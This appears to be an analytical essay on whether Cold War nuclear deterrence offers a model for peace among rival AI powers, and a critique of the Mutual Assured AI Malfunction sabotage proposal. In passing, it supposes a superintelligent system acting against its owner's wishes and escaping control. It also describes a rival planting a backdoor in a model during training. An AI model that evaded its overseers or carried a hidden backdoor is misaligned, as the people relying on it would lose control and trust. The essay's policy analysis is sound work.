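# Does the Cold War Balance of Power Hold for AI? The Case Against the Analogy and the Replies

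## The Cold War balance and the conditions it depended on

Writers on the long-run future of artificial intelligence distinguish two broad outcomes. In one, a single system, company or state gains such a large lead that nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an actor a singleton. In the other, several states or other actors have advanced AI and none can dominate the rest. Bostrom named this the multipolar scenario in chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A reading group's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 17*, defines it as "a situation where no single agent takes over the world".

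Most of Bostrom's chapter concerns economics rather than war: what happens to wages when machines do nearly every job for less, who owns the capital, and how fast a population of copyable minds would grow. He also asked whether a world of many powers would last, since a further technological leap or a treaty might still merge them into one. Some later writers treat such a world as lasting. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog essay, contrasts rule by one AI with a "stable-ish equilibrium", or at least a long period, in which many AIs hold roughly equal power. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay, argues instead that relative strength will shift too sharply for any such arrangement to last long, and that one nation may end up able to disable the others' militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, with minimal retaliation.

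Anyone who expects there to be several AI powers has to explain what would stop them from fighting, and the obvious precedent is the Cold War. From the late 1940s to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, for most of that time with enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other, but they never went to war with each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Seth Baum and colleagues drew on this precedent in 2022, suggesting that credible threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist in relative peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops a related idea into a full proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states threaten to sabotage any rival's rush to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).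 Whether the precedent supports these ideas depends on why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war.

### Balance, deterrence and the second strike

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz built neorealism, his theory of international politics, on the fact that no government stands above states. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he argued that each state must see to its own safety, and that its efforts alarm the others. A state that buys arms purely for defence looks like a threat, so its neighbours arm too, which confirms its original fear. In his view, this problem, known as the security dilemma, would keep causing wars even if every state wanted only to be safe.

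A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no actor can safely attack or subdue the others. States create one by arming and by joining forces against whoever grows too strong, as they did against Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. In each case the coalition turned the expanding state back by fighting it. Waltz observed that leaders kept persuading themselves that clever diplomacy would spare them the usual outcome. A balance can limit how far one state expands without preventing war, which should worry anyone who hopes that a balance will keep the peace among AI powers.

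Hopes for a peaceful balance therefore rest specifically on deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. The strategist Bernard Brodie saw in 1946 that the atomic bomb had moved deterrence to the centre of military policy. The military had existed to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (quoted in an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute). Waltz explained that before nuclear weapons a government could believe that it would probably win and that defeat would be bearable, whereas a government wondering whether it will lose two cities or ten can believe neither.

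This reasoning works only if the victim has second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. When both sides have it, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Waltz also argued that a second-strike force is enough. A state that relies on tanks and aircraft must keep comparing itself with its rivals, but once its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons is safe, extra warheads neither make it more secure nor increase the threat to others, which in principle eases the security dilemma.

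Vulnerable forces have the opposite effect. If each side knows that either could disarm the other by firing first, a government that wants no war may still strike during a confrontation simply because it fears that the other is about to. Crisis stability is the absence of this pressure. A small arsenal can increase the pressure. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the Soviet Union's few weapons in the 1950s discouraged an American attack in peacetime, but would have been the Americans' first target if war had begun anyway. Avey (2023) gives this example in *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four recent books on nuclear strategy.

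MAD also makes it hard to see why anyone would believe a nuclear threat, since carrying it out would mean suicide. Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the main theorists of deterrence, answered that states compete in taking risks. A government cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, but it can take steps that make one more likely to start by chance, and the side that cares more about the outcome will tolerate more of that danger. Robert Jervis added that the side defending the status quo usually cares more, and that mutual vulnerability magnifies this advantage. Avey notes that the two ideas fit together badly. If both sides run risks at once, war becomes more likely, and Schelling even contemplated conventional war as a means of raising the risk. Rivals also do not always agree about who is defending the status quo, and a missile deployment that one government regards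 as an innocent deterrent can look like blackmail to the other.

### The deterrence condition

A simple inequality, meant only as a device for explanation, puts these pieces in one place. Deterrence holds when

**a × s × w × C > G**

Here *a* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, *s* is the chance that the victim's retaliatory forces survive, *w* is the chance that the victim retaliates if both happen, *C* is the damage that retaliation does to the attacker, and *G* is what the attacker gains. The left-hand side is the damage an attacker should expect. The numbers below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

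| Invented case | a | s | w | C | Expected cost | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1000 | about 846 | 100 | Deterrence holds |
| Covert sabotage | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 200 | 30 | 100 | Deterrence fails |

Nuclear deterrence has a wide margin: even if the chance that the retaliatory forces survive falls from 0.95 to 0.12, the expected loss is still about 107, just above the gain. This illustrates Waltz's point that deterrence requires "uncertainty of response, not certainty", since the possibility of losing everything can be enough to deter a state. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, places this view at the optimistic end of expert opinion on how survivable a force must be. The chapter also distinguishes capability (*s*) from will (*w*) and treats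 capability as the more basic of the two. Doubts about will are most serious when a state tries to protect an ally or to deter attacks that do not threaten its own existence.

Sabotage is that kind of attack. It leaves the victim's missiles intact, so *s* is 1, but the expected cost is still too low to deter. Perfect identification would raise that cost only to 60. Certain retaliation, with identification still at one half, would raise it to 100, which equals the gain and so would not deter. Deterrence requires raising both *a* and *w*. If each were 0.8, the expected cost would be 128. In practice the two are likely to rise and fall together, because a government that is half sure who attacked it has good reason not to retaliate.

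The values that matter are the ones the attacker believes, and governments do not all think about deterrence alike. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) shows that in Russian doctrine "deterrence" means a continuous effort, in peace as well as war, to shape an adversary's behaviour by military and non-military means. A Western government may therefore see aggression in actions that Moscow intends as deterrence.

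The other caution concerns *G*, the gain from attacking. The inequality assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting. But a state that expects a rival to overtake it permanently may think waiting is its worst option. Its gain from attacking then includes avoiding that defeat, which is the logic of preventive war. If a lead in AI promised permanent dominance, *G* could grow as large as *C*, and the comfortable nuclear margin would disappear even if the other three terms stayed the same.

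### Time, command and counting

The formula also does not account for how long a government has to decide. A long-range missile takes only about half an hour to arrive. But a government with a secure second strike, such as submarines that will survive the impact, can wait to find out whether the warning was real and still retaliate, which mattered during the false alarms of the Cold War. Zatsepina expects AI in early-warning and command systems to shorten decision times further, and sees the main danger in systems that work as designed but misread the other side's signals.

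Deterrence also depends on someone being in charge of both the attack and the second strike. Waltz's theory treats each state as a single actor. This simplification was acceptable for the superpowers because chains of command controlled their nuclear weapons, and a threat to Moscow reached the people who could order or forbid a launch. It is harder to defend for AI. Private companies lead development, as the Modern War Institute essay points out, and a superintelligent system might act against its owner's wishes, which a nuclear weapon could not do. Threatening a government does little good if it did not order the attack and could not have prevented it.

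The balance also depended on each side being able to count the other's weapons. A state can stop building once it has enough only if it can tell that its rival lacks the means to disarm it. Missile silos show up in satellite photographs, and arms control treaties relied on this. According to the same essay, probably no one will have comparable evidence about AI, because neither side's intelligence services are likely to know when the other has reached superintelligence or when its systems have begun to improve themselves. A state that cannot measure its rival's position has to guess, and the security dilemma pushes it to guess high.

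### Two powers or many

The Cold War was also a contest between two great powers, which international relations scholars call a bipolar world. They reserve "multipolar" for three or more powers, while writers on AI use it for any outcome short of a singleton. A future in which only the United States and China have superintelligence is therefore multipolar in Bostrom's sense but bipolar in Waltz's. Waltz thought that whether there were two great powers or more strongly affected the risk of war.

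Kenneth Waltz had argued since *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that a system with two great powers is more stable than one with many. His best illustration compares 1914 with 1956. Before the First World War, the members of each European alliance were near equals, and each needed its partners to stay secure. If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow, and Russia was bound to France in the same way. The most reckless member could therefore set policy for its whole side. In 1956 Britain and France tried something similar when they attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and presented Washington with a fait accompli. The United States refused to go along and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could discipline its allies because its own safety did not depend on them.

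In a two-power world, each side also knows who its enemy is and responds promptly to trouble. With five powers, each may hope that another will deal with the problem, and an aggressor may hope, as Hitler did, that its opponents will never unite. Five powers form ten pairs, while two form only one. Waltz added in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows, and that the strength of coalitions is hard to estimate. With more than two powers, the term *a* in the inequality falls too, because an anonymous attack no longer has one obvious suspect.

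Waltz thought that two powers tend to overreact, while many powers tend to miscalculate. He judged overreaction the lesser evil because at worst it wastes money on arms and possibly brings limited wars. A war that is limited for the great powers can still devastate the country where it is fought, as the Korean War did. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer had argued in the 1960s that many powers were safer, partly because in a bipolar world every quarrel sets the same two camps against each other. The historical record cannot settle the disagreement, because the nuclear age has had one long bipolar contest and no comparable multipolar one. Waltz himself doubted that bipolarity alone explained the long peace, and gave much of the credit to nuclear weapons.

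### Did MAD keep the peace?

Waltz wrote in 1988 that the probability of major war among nuclear-armed states "approaches zero". He held what scholars call the theory of the nuclear revolution, which predicts much more than the absence of war. Avey lists what should follow if victory is impossible and everyone knows it: arms races become pointless, allies and strategic territory lose much of their value, preventive war loses its purpose, and crises become rare because the challenger can expect to back down.

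The superpowers did not behave like this. They built tens of thousands of warheads, courted allies everywhere and kept looking for ways to destroy each other's forces. Waltz found the build-up puzzling and attributed it to the two countries' domestic politics. Since 2020, a group of critics has argued instead that the leaders were acting sensibly and the theory was wrong. Brendan Green bases his version of this argument on declassified papers from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. According to a review from Air University, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that stalemate is hard to reach, that it need not last, and that even under stalemate it can be difficult to deter conventional attack.

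Their technical case concerns the term *s*. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press had already argued that better technology makes arsenals harder to hide and protect, so deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". Accurate missiles threaten hardened silos, and new sensors make hidden forces easier to find. In *Correspondence* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas replied that the pair had given no technically valid basis for this judgement about American missile submarines, and therefore doubted that a new era had arrived. The objection has force because one surviving submarine can carry enough warheads for a devastating reply. It does not address the historical claim about how the superpowers behaved.

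Avey reports that all the critics concede that nuclear weapons make major war between their owners less likely, and he finds a reason in their own accounts, the fear that a small fight would grow out of control. The inequality supports the same conclusion. When *C* is vast, an arsenal that would probably not survive can still deter, so peace could have lasted even through periods when the stalemate was shaky. The critics have refuted the idea that mutual vulnerability, once reached, continues without effort and that states can then relax.

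Luck may also explain why the Cold War ended without catastrophe, and a single case cannot show how likely catastrophe was. Zatsepina cites a 2014 study of close calls by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, which concluded that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use had been higher than previously thought.

The Cold War never reached a settled equilibrium, so optimists cannot use it to promise one for AI. At most, they can point out that two rivals avoided direct war while they armed constantly, fought through clients and repeatedly frightened themselves. Pessimists prove little by showing that an AI balance would be precarious and need constant work, because the same was true of the nuclear balance. They have to show that AI removes the near certainty about who had attacked and the enormous damage that retaliation would cause, which made war unattractive even when the nuclear balance was shaky.

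### The nuclear comparison in research on AI

The comparison is common enough that Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has surveyed the literature on it. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that examines the nuclear domain to draw lessons for governing AI, and found 43 articles and reports. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case or theory, that make no recommendations, or that only propose extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

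She sorts the 43 works by the problem they address. Some study the birth of the technology, such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed. Others cover international security, including deterrence, arms races and the control of key inputs, with advanced chips in place of uranium. Many concern international institutions, especially whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of those stress how badly the model fits. The rest discuss domestic safety rules and draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations, which has little to do with the Cold War.

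Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Critics object that AI is general-purpose software, largely in private hands and hard to detect, while a nuclear weapon is a specific physical thing under state control. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides a developed vocabulary for strategic rivalry, helps people avoid policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, and people can also learn from finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

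Hatz's selection limits what the figure of 43 can show. A search for authors who draw lessons from nuclear history will find people who think it has lessons, and is likely to miss critics who reject the analogy in a few pages. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for example, argues that equating AI with nuclear war revives the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War. It prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, a slow and uncertain cascade of failures. Some of the works Hatz includes also give little support to the hope for a balance. Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races in 2022 and found particular dangers where competitors are closely matched, as they are in a balance of power.

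More importantly, hopes for a peaceful multipolar world rely on a use of the analogy that Hatz does not defend. A strategist can borrow the word "deterrence" from the Cold War whether or not AI resembles nuclear weapons. But Baum and colleagues suggest that rival AI powers could coexist under threat of retaliation, and that prediction comes true only if a victim can identify its attacker, still has the means to retaliate, and is willing to use them.

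## The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Two of its three parts are fairly conventional. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and that they keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third part is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a plan for states to deter rivals from seeking sole possession of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects.

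Hendrycks and colleagues revised the paper in April 2025, and that version is still the one under discussion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite it in their October 2026 article, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered their critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the main later statement of the case. When Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre, shared the essay, he said it perhaps made the case for AI deterrence better than the original had.

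### Why a rival would want to stop the project

If one state could build superintelligence while nobody else had anything close, its rivals would have a reason to stop the project whether or not the state could control the system. If it kept control, it would have a workforce of superhuman scientists and engineers, and could produce new missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone could respond to them. Hendrycks and Khoja think this speed matters more than any particular weapon. It might even let the state escape nuclear retaliation. Promises of good behaviour would not help much, since Russia, for example, would hardly stake its existence on an American assurance. If the state lost control, the system would threaten everybody, including the state's allies.

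The argument depends on a large gap between the leader and the rest, and in 2025 the gap was small. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), put China only about six months behind the United States. They doubted that any country would pull far ahead, partly because a laggard could steal the leader's models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the gap could widen through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They cite a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about doing a decade of research in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

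A defender of the paper, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, agreed that the gap between rivals is what matters and concluded that stealing a rival's model is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. This reading is sensible, but it makes the case for MAIM conditional, because the powers have little reason to attack each other's data centres if theft or slow progress keeps the gap small.

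### From espionage to missiles

The proposal arranges the possible responses as a ladder. It starts with espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building, and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sees two uses for a ladder. It gives the target chances to back down, and it lets the attacker, who cannot know in advance whether the gentler methods work, find out before trying the harsher ones.

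Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes what these rungs might contain, adding his own ideas to those in the original paper. A state could hire criminals in the target country to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid. It could assassinate leading researchers. After conventional missiles, he lists tactical nuclear weapons and finally high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse would ruin electronics across a continent. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

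Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to be drawn to sabotage in any case, and present the rest of the proposal as a way to make the results less dangerous. They say governments should explain in advance how they would escalate and which national interests are at stake, and keep discussing their red lines, meaning the developments that would provoke an attack. Governments should also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as hostile. They should open those projects to some outside checking, for instance by verifying where advanced chips are located and letting AI systems help to inspect data centres. The simplest version of the proposal needs no treaty, but the more stable versions involve verification and enforcement. The whole arrangement is meant to last only some years, until states can move to one they can verify better.

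### Prevention in place of retaliation

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but under MAIM states threaten to prevent a capability from being developed, while under MAD they threaten to punish an attack that has already happened.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival sees as an imminent threat |
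| What the response destroys | The attacker's country | The project, at least at first |
| What the response requires | Weapons that survive a first strike | A project that is still open to attack |
| What waiting costs | Little, if the second strike is safe | Possibly everything |

The last row matters most for stability, and a formal model helps to explain why. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) asks how valuable a prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worth attempting. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of making the attempt. Striking and waiting are equally attractive when the prize is worth

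**V\* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π**

With invented values of 10 for I and 1,000 for D, a strike with a 90% chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 122. If the chance is 10%, the prize must exceed 9,100, whereas a state that does not strike survives.

In the model's version of an AI race, waiting is dangerous. The state that comes second ends up with roughly nothing if the winner controls its AI, and is ruined along with the winner if it does not. The second state also has no retaliatory force left to deter the winner. MAIM is meant to fix this by letting the second state stop the first before the race is over. That can work only if the second state acts in time, which MAD never required.

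Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution, retaliatory forces that survive, and retaliation that gets through. They conclude that MAIM lacks some of these and that the rest are uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. They argue that a state disrupts a project because it fears the project, so it doesn't need to identify an attacker or have forces that can survive an attack. (The AI break-ins of 2026 raise the separate problem of how a victim would identify a saboteur.) They say that the parallel with MAD was a teaching aid and that the argument rests on features of AI itself. They prefer a comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

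This is a fair reply to those particular conditions. But if MAIM does not work as MAD did, the long peace between the superpowers is no evidence that it would succeed. The relevant history is then that of states deciding whether to attack a rival before it grew stronger, as American leaders had to decide after 1945. The Iranian comparison is even less reassuring, because Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

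### Red lines

AI development has no event as easy to recognize as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect a leading state to exploit this by salami slicing, moving forward in steps so small that none seems worth a war. It might add computing power steadily, or make each training run slightly larger than the last.

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at the intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. He thinks a recursion would be recognisable and would probably need months to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to interfere. Abecassis thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A state that lets AI systems write software on their own, which is an ordinary use, may be only a short step from directing them to build a weapon against nuclear command systems. Some people also expect a recursion to run too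 quickly for outsiders to identify it.

Abecassis also sees problems with states drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible. Training a model to program better also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the company intends this. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and a finished model can gain further abilities when someone adds tools or more training. If the people who build the system cannot say when it will cross the line, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to do better. This difficulty of seeing a rival's progress is Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism in the AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

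The proposal is also circular. According to the original paper, the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state needs those inspections to see whether its rival has crossed the line, and until it can see that, it cannot credibly threaten to punish the crossing. Abecassis sees only one way out, which is to threaten targets that are easier to find, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI. He admits that this would look like blackmail.

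Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not require exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Courts also apply inexact standards, such as "reasonable". Governments can clarify a vague line by talking, and if talks fail, the first mild act of sabotage will show the other side that it has gone too far. They also say that most projections have the recursion taking months to years. If it turned out to be too fast for a red line, the same inspections could support an earlier one.

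They are right that vague threats can deter. Delaney adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has announced exactly what would get one shot down, but the risk makes Russia more cautious. In these examples, the provocation is plain to see, whether it is a blacked-out city or a jet over Estonia, and only the penalty is uncertain. With a recursion, the rival may not know that anything has happened. Ambiguity about the penalty doesn't help the rival detect it, so the reply depends on the inspections, and the circle that Abecassis describes remains.

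The recursion also has no clear starting point. Rendall and colleagues suggest that its early stages have arguably begun, given how much AI coding agents now contribute to AI engineering. If so, states would have to decide which further step to forbid.

### Sabotage that only delays

A threat to sabotage an AI project deters only if the damage would last, and Abecassis, after reviewing the methods, doubts that it would. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could restore the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware with different owners, some of whom could defend themselves by switching off the power. In war games he cites, the United States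 and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both countries kept going more slowly. He grants that the sample is limited. War games also reflect what their designers believe about sabotage, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work.

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a different difficulty in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), which Hendrycks and Khoja quote at length. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it may as well defy it.

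A little algebra shows how much this objection demands of the saboteur. Let V be what success is worth to the racing state, K what the attempt costs, and d the chance that sabotage defeats it. If losing the project is the only penalty, the state still gains by racing whenever

**(1 − d) × V > K**

If V is 1,000 and K is 50, both invented values, sabotage that works four times in five leaves an expected prize of 200, well above K, so the state races. Sabotage deters only if it is more than 95% reliable. A nuclear first strike is easier to deter. Under the earlier formula for such a strike, with the same invented costs and a prize of 1,000, the victim's forces need only about an even chance of surviving, because a failed strike brings retaliation as well as the loss of the prize. Deterrence theorists call a threat to make an act fail "denial" and a threat to inflict harm in response "punishment".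 MAIM begins as denial, which has to be nearly perfect when the prize is world dominance.

But V could be smaller. A government that seriously feared losing control of its own superintelligence would value the prize much less, so less reliable sabotage would be enough to deter it. Abecassis also notes that governments often dislike risk more than such a calculation assumes, and might avoid a huge investment that would probably be destroyed.

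Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it stops nothing permanently. If rivals aim their threats specifically at recursion, even a state determined to race no matter what has a reason to choose slower and safer methods. It must also divert money and talent from research to protection. If it ignores every warning, its rivals at least learn how determined it is. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the most determined state would not be deterred, but they doubt that any state would press on once it foresaw such a response.

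Delay may also matter more than the critics allow. If China was six months behind, as the 2025 estimate held, an attack that delayed the American project by six months would have erased the lead, provided that China kept working. But China's continued work would also make the attack more provocative. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while building its own, and would be more willing to settle if China held back as well.

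He adds that, without destroying anything, a rival might hide a backdoor in a model during training or merely claim to have done so. A government that could no longer trust its own AI would hesitate to use it in weapons, so its lead in AI would lose much of its military value.

### Hardened and dispersed computing

The state under threat can make its project harder to attack by putting data centres underground, spreading training over many sites or improving its defences against hackers. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer deterrence to racing, but they worry that large AI projects could become hard to hack or sabotage by stealth. Deterrence would then rest on ballistic missiles alone, an arrangement they consider dangerously unstable.

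Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nobody can quickly harden an AI project against attack. The best data centres are hard to put underground because they are enormous and give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply of advanced chips depends on so few links that a powerful state could interrupt it for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would slow a project down while its competitors moved ahead. The commenter who defended the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article added that a rival could treat the construction of a large underground data centre as grounds for attack.

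That last idea has an advantage, since satellites can detect a large excavation more easily than spies can detect a recursion. But it would also move the red line from a dangerous activity to a protective one. A company may want stronger walls around its models because it fears criminals, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want states to keep powerful AI away from rogue actors. This is a form of the security dilemma, because a rival cannot easily tell which purpose the walls serve.

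The conflict is only partial, because protection that keeps out a criminal gang may still let in a major intelligence service. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose only the highest level of security, which he calls level 5, so that states can watch one another's projects and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. This is a strange request to make of a government, and some of the advice governments hear conflicts with it. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, calls for an American strategy to deter the theft of AI models and sabotage of the systems that run them. It proposes that Washington commit itself to specific penalties, such as economic sanctions, and keep the detailed plans secret while announcing a deliberately vaguer policy to adversaries.

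### Reasons to strike early

If sabotage works only while a project is vulnerable, and the project is becoming less vulnerable, a rival that intends to act should act soon. Poor information makes this pressure more dangerous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn that a government might attack prematurely because it overestimates its rival's progress, and Arnold warns that sudden jumps in capability could catch governments off guard. A submarine captain during the Cold War could wait out a false alarm, but a saboteur who waits for certainty may act only after the project is no longer vulnerable.

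Hendrycks and Khoja accept nearly all of this. They say that without cooperative measures, rational states would probably escalate early or by mistake, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' work. But they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM, which they say adds warnings, inspections and intermediate steps to a contest that would otherwise have none.

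The reply works against the charge that MAIM creates the danger from nothing, but it depends on the assumption that states would be ready to sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed a doctrine of doing so. Rendall and colleagues question this because superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies are less complacent, since their job already includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing attacks on it. They may well be right about the agencies, but political leaders decide whether to launch an attack, which is a less routine step than preparing one.

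Other writers try to reduce the fear that drives a rival to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might reassure countries tempted into preventive conflict. One of its ideas is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the document that governs how an AI model behaves. Delaney discusses a similar rule, under which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a successor without the rule. He thinks it might help a little, but a state with overwhelming power could later change its mind, and nobody could stop it.

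### Escalation between nuclear powers

A state can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering a cyberattack on American data centres would have to judge whether it would count as damaging enough, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous. They might prefer the risk of domination by an America with superintelligent AI to the risk of nuclear war.

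This creates a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, who use the same American threat as their example of a vague red line that works. If it does keep rivals from attacking the power grid, it should also discourage them from attacking the data centres and power stations on which American AI depends, which makes a Chinese threat to attack those facilities less believable.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja's broader answer is that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and a rival that interferes is defending itself. They expect diplomatic norms to shift toward this view as the stakes become clear, and note that MAD would have seemed absurd to many people in 1930. Norms do change, but the victim of the first strike will judge it by the norms of that day. For now, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, governments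 regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable.

The escalation ladder is supposed to let both sides stop at a low rung, but Abecassis sees pressure to climb it. If sabotage only delays AI development, and delay does not deter, the threatening state must rely on the upper rungs, where it attacks things other than AI. The threat then changes from denial to punishment, directed at a nuclear-armed country that does not believe it has done anything wrong.

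Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from pursuing what looks like harmless research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining permanent dominance, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. Taiwan makes the risk more immediate, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

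### Delaney's three premises

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later tried to quantify the argument. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads in AI and that China is the state considering sabotage. He states the argument as three premises and estimates the probability of each.

The first is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence, by which he means that the Communist Party falls from power or China ceases to be a great power. He puts this at about 70%. China follows American AI closely, but he has the impression that influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that present methods will lead to superintelligence.

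The second premise is that China will act if it expects this. Delaney counts the premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. He puts its probability at about 60%, because the reasons for attacking are strong but the habits of governments weigh against it.

The third is that the United States will back down after this to avoid a world war. He also gives this about 60%. He argues that most Americans do not see world dominance as a priority, but politicians may find it humiliating to yield or may think China is bluffing.

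Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney presents this as the chance that the dynamic slows AI development by at least six months and perhaps by much more.

He says he is treating the premises as largely independent, but strictly he does not need to. If his 60% for the second premise assumes that the first is true, and his 60% for the third assumes that both are, the multiplication is correct however closely the premises are connected. He does need to have kept to those assumptions when he chose the numbers, which is harder than it sounds. The premises are certainly connected, since, as he notes, China is less likely to attack if it thinks the United States will hit back.

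The table changes one premise at a time and leaves Delaney's other figures alone.

| Case | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 25% |
| China certain to expect disempowerment | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% |
| China certain to attack effectively | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 42% |
| The United States certain to back down | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 42% |
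| China half as likely to attack effectively | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 13% |

Even complete certainty about one premise does not raise the combined probability to one half, but putting all three at about 79% would. A single event would often change the probabilities of several premises at once. For example, if the United States publicly promised severe retaliation, China would be less likely to attack and American leaders would find it harder to back down. With the second and third premises both at 40%, the combined probability falls to 11%.

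The 25% counts only cases in which the attacks cause the six-month delay and the United States then backs down. The delay is part of the second premise, so on Delaney's figures its chance is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whatever the United States does next. The third premise, that the United States backs down, reduces this to 25%. The remaining 17% is the chance that China seriously damages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. Not all of these cases would end in war, but they are the ones the critics fear, and they are about two thirds as likely as success.

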